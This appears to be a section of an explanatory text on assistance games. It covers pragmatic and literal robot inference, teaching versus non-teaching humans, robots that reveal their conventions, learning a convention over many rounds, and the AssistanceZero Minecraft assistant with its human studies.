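### Settling the goal in one move

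In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) found a class of games in which the person loses nothing by teaching the robot. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, the person first. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top.

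Suppose the robot gives the wide shape a prior probability of 0.2, and the person puts a block at the side. Somebody who wanted the wide shape would certainly do this. Somebody who wanted the tall shape could equally well have started with either block, so a literal robot gives the action a probability of ½ in that case. The probability of the wide shape becomes

(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × ½) = 1/3

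The robot still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts its block on top. If the person had put their block on top, the robot would have put its own at the side, which also makes the tall shape. Whenever the prior probability of the wide shape is below 1/3, the person cannot get it whatever they do. Assuming people are more rational does not help, because the side is a perfectly good place to start the tall shape.

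A pragmatic robot reasons that a person who wanted the tall shape would put their block on top, because even a literal robot would understand that move. It therefore takes a block at the side to mean the wide shape. If the person is perfectly rational and reasons in this way, the robot can be certain of the goal after one move. Both signals are also correct building moves, so the person loses nothing by sending them. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that when each goal has its own signal that the person can send without loss, one round of such reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies for the whole game.

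The reasoning needs a starting point, which in this game is the literal effects of the blocks. The reasoning would not help with the two buttons, because pressing either one does nothing by itself. A literal robot therefore learns nothing from a press, and the person has no reason to prefer one button to the other.

Even with the blocks, the person may have very little reason to choose the top. A literal robot that always acted on its best guess would complete the tall shape from either starting move. The top is better only because the model allows the robot to make occasional mistakes. The model's formulas make the top worth 0.44 points more than the side if the literal robot's choices are very noisy (β = 1), but this advantage falls to 0.07 points at β = 5 and 0.003 at β = 10 as the choices become less noisy. Many people might not notice such a small difference and would start with whichever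 block was nearer.

### When the person is not teaching

A pragmatic robot would misunderstand those people. Suppose people want the wide shape 20% of the time, as the robot expects. People who want the tall shape but are not trying to teach put their block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot then builds the wrong shape. The table shows how often each pair would complete the right shape.

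| Person | Robot | Right shape |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches | Pragmatic | 100% |
| Teaches | Literal | 80% |
| Does not teach | Literal | 80% |
| Does not teach | Pragmatic | 60% |

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that the four pairs come in this order, possibly with ties, in any game with a shared reward. The proof has three steps:

1. The pragmatic robot is the best response to a person who teaches, so the first pair does at least as well as the second.
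2. Teaching is meant to improve results with a literal robot. If it does not make them worse, the second pair does at least as well as the third.
3. The literal robot is the best response to a person who does not teach, so the third pair does at least as well as the fourth.

It follows that a literal robot with a teacher never does worse than a pragmatic robot with someone who is not teaching, so a designer who has no idea how people will behave has a reason to choose the literal robot. The pragmatic robot can still be the better choice if enough people teach. In the block example, it would do better on average if more than half of them did.

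Milli and Dragan also tested both kinds of robot on recordings of 60 Mechanical Turk workers from an earlier experiment. The participants moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. The tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points per step, so there were eight possible sets of rules. Some participants earned money only for their own moves. The researchers told the others that another person would learn from their demonstration, and that they would receive a bonus for that person's points too. These participants more often visited several safe colours and went over safe tiles repeatedly.

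Each robot then had to work out the rules from the recordings. As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were not teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But with people who were trying to teach, the pragmatic robot also did slightly worse than the literal one, though not significantly. This happened even though its model of teaching came from cognitive science and the researchers had used settings chosen to match these demonstrations.

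One reason may be that people differ. The teaching model was the better description of only 70% of the participants asked to teach. In a simulated population with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate than the literal one in simulation, so real people must have departed from the model in other ways.

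Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control even if its model of them is wrong. A person who learns how the robot interprets blocks can get either shape every time. If a literal robot strongly expects the tall shape, a person cannot get the wide one, however well they understand the robot. This is a good argument for a robot that somebody will use for months, but a weaker one for a robot with new users, who do not yet know how it interprets their actions. The block experiment had no human participants, so it does not show how quickly people would learn this.

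### Better predictions and worse inferences

A more accurate model of people does not necessarily help the robot. Milli and Dragan tried a mixture of the literal and teaching models, which predicted the participants' moves much better than either model alone but did not improve the robot's guesses about the rules.

They explain how this can happen with a small numerical example, which translates easily to a kitchen. Suppose a robot has records of nine meals. On three occasions the person wanted salad, and started with spinach twice and tomato once. On six occasions they wanted soup, and started with tomato twice and bread four times. The robot compares two models of the person. Both describe salad correctly, but they differ on soup:

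| Model | Chance of starting soup with tomato | Chance of starting soup with bread |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| B | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model A matches the records exactly and gives them four times the probability that model B does. If the robot considers the two meals equally likely and then sees the person start with tomato, it infers a probability of 1/2 for soup using model A and 2/3 using model B. The person wanted soup in two of the three recorded meals that started with tomato, so model B gives the better inference even though it is less accurate.

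Model B succeeds here because its error cancels another: the robot does not know that the person wants soup twice as often as salad. If it did, it would also reach 2/3 with model A, so the example is no reason to prefer inaccurate models. It shows that a designer should test a model of people on the inferences or assistance it produces, since predicting actions well does not guarantee either.

### Robots that reveal their conventions

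A robot can show people how it interprets their actions instead of guessing how they will behave. Jonnavittula and Losey (2022) studied this in *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy*, using a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The robot guesses which object the person wants and helps move the arm there. The paper describes the task as an assistance game with several equally good solutions, or conventions. For example, pushing the joystick up could mean the notepad and pushing it down could mean the marker beside it, or the reverse.

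The robot keeps to one convention and teaches it through its movements. At each moment, it picks the object the person most probably wants and calculates which joystick movement would have made that choice clearest. It then moves the arm in that direction, unless the detour is too large. For example, the arm exaggerates its path towards the notepad and stays clear of the marker. The person can copy this movement next time to make their choice clear sooner.

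Twenty-seven participants were split into three groups. One group worked with a robot that revealed its convention, one received written descriptions of the convention, and one learned by trial and error. The researchers counted an attempt as successful if the person completed the task with fewer joystick inputs than the average participant. The group whose robot revealed its convention did significantly better than the trial-and-error group in all three arrangements of the objects, and better than the group with written descriptions in two. It also did best with a deliberately unintuitive convention, in which small left-and-right movements meant a drawer and larger ones meant a soup can.

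Eight of the nine people in the first group adapted after one or two attempts. The ninth found the robot's interventions confusing and kept pushing the other way to cancel them. People did not carry the convention over to a new arrangement of objects, and the robot's confidence in the correct object rose by only 2 to 4 percentage points in all three groups. The robot gave no help in that test, so people may have seen no reason to exaggerate.

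This approach solves the coordination problem by having the person adapt to the robot. It suits a task with a few known objects, where the robot can demonstrate the kind of movement the person should make. The robot still has to guess first which object the person wants, and if it guesses wrong, it will demonstrate the signal for a different object.

### Learning a convention over many rounds

The players could also start without a convention and develop one together. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a game with many rounds. In each round, the human sees their current preference and acts, and the assistant sees the action and responds. Both then see the reward.

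In the button example, the assistant could keep a separate record for each button. Whenever the person pressed blue, it would try one of the objects and see how many points it earned. It would gradually learn what blue meant, which an agent restricted to convention-free play could never do. This is difficult because the person may be changing their code at the same time. The researchers propose that the person change plans rarely and that the assistant adapt quickly when they do.

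Over enough rounds, their algorithms earn the players at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the total reward that the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight, would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt.

Over T rounds, the total shortfall from the 63% mark grows roughly in proportion to T^(3/4), so halving the average shortfall per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players share a code from the beginning, the total grows roughly in proportion to √T, and halving the average takes four times as many rounds.

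The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The human follows an algorithm that the researchers specify. It plans for both players on the basis of past preferences. The assistant has more freedom and can use any learning method that adapts well enough.
- The assistant sees the exact reward after each round. A person who gets coffee instead of tea may complain, but they do not usually give a score.
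- The preferences are fixed before the first round, though they can differ from round to round. The guarantee does not cover people whose preferences change in response to what the assistant does.
- The faster rate requires a code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies. The players have to agree on this code before they start.

The result proves that two players can efficiently develop a useful convention from experience. But the proof assumes that the human follows a carefully designed learning program, so the guarantee does not yet apply to an assistant working with an ordinary person.

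### An assistant for Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft experiment had more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while most earlier experiments with assistance games had around ten or fewer. A player and an assistant build in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, with ten block types including air. Together they earn 1 point for every correct block they place or wrong block they remove, and lose 1 point for every mistake.

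The researchers fixed a model of the human player, which reduced the game to a single-agent problem, and looked for the assistant's best response. They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The assistant did not know the goal, so early in training it mostly put blocks in the wrong places and lost points. As a result, it learned to build almost nothing. Even after the researchers adjusted the rewards and the training, it built only about 7% of the house.

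Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. Before each action, it works as follows:

1. A neural network reads the history of the game. For every location, it estimates the probability of each type of block in the finished house. It also predicts the person's next action, suggests promising actions for the assistant, and estimates how many points are still to come.
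2. A search program simulates possible continuations. It chooses an action for the assistant and draws the person's action from the network's predictions.
3. It scores each simulated action by averaging over the possible houses. If a location should contain a plank with probability 0.7, placing one there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. At a probability of 0.4, it is worth −0.2, so waiting is better.
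4. After many simulations, the assistant favours the actions that the search chose most often.

The network learns from the finished games, and the process repeats. With the same simulated player that PPO had failed to help, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the player's own building actions from 200 to 158.

### Eight models of a Minecraft player

The assistant can only be as good as its model of the player, so the researchers compared eight player models. Two learned to build by reinforcement learning, using PPO and AlphaZero, without any human data. Three were trained to imitate recorded human play. The last three used piKL, which combines an imitation model with search, much like the improved human model that Hu and colleagues built for Hanabi.

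The recordings came from only five people in 18 building sessions. They built alone in half and with an experienced player as their assistant in the other half. Each kind of clone had three versions, one trained on the solo sessions, one on the assisted sessions, and one on both.

The table compares some of the models. Prediction error measures how badly a model predicted the actions of people building alone. The other columns show how much of the house each model had completed when it built by itself.

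| Model | Prediction error | After 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone, all data | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, all data | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The models without human data built far too fast and predicted people poorly. The clone predicted people best but built too slowly, because its small mistakes accumulated. The piKL model predicted people slightly less accurately than the clone but built at almost the same speed as people.

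They then trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all eight. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall, and the two models without human data produced the worst. The most accurate predictor was therefore not the best training partner. This was because it built slowly, not because of the effect that Milli and Dragan described. Cloned human partners in Overcooked had a similar weakness.

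### From simulation to people

In the final comparison, the researchers tested the assistant trained with the piKL model of all the data against two assistants that learned by imitation. The first learned to predict the next building action from 10,000 simulated sessions without seeing the goal, and acted when it was confident, like a program that autocompletes code. The second was a copy of the first, trained further on the recordings of the experienced human assistant. The table shows the results with the simulated player.

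| Assistant | Player's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 240 | 2% |
| Trained on a human assistant | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

AssistanceZero had an advantage in this test because it had trained with the same simulated player. The imitation-trained assistant also had only nine sessions of a human assistant to learn from, although the researchers tried 540 combinations of settings to improve its performance. The results do not show how AssistanceZero would compare with an assistant trained on far more human data.

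Sixteen people then took part in a more demanding test. Each built one house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with a human expert. Each participant had a different house, and AssistanceZero had not trained on any of these houses. The researchers did not tell participants anything about the assistants.

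Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, after a participant broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed several more.

This is the strongest evidence so far that an assistant can help people without knowing their exact goal or their personal habits. The assistant worked with new users even though its model of human behaviour came from only five other people. The task made this easier, because most actions in Minecraft have a direct effect on the house. A person who places a row of blocks is usually building a wall, whatever conventions they follow.

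The experiment left little opportunity for new conventions to develop. Each person built only one house with each assistant. AssistanceZero's predictions also depend only on the history of the current house, so it could not have learned over several houses that a particular person breaks a single block to ask for help.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the same method to chatbots. Messages would replace building actions, and a language model would play a user whose task the assistant could not see. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions when a request was unclear. But it would learn what requests mean from simulated users, so its success with real users would depend on whether they express their wishes in similar ways.
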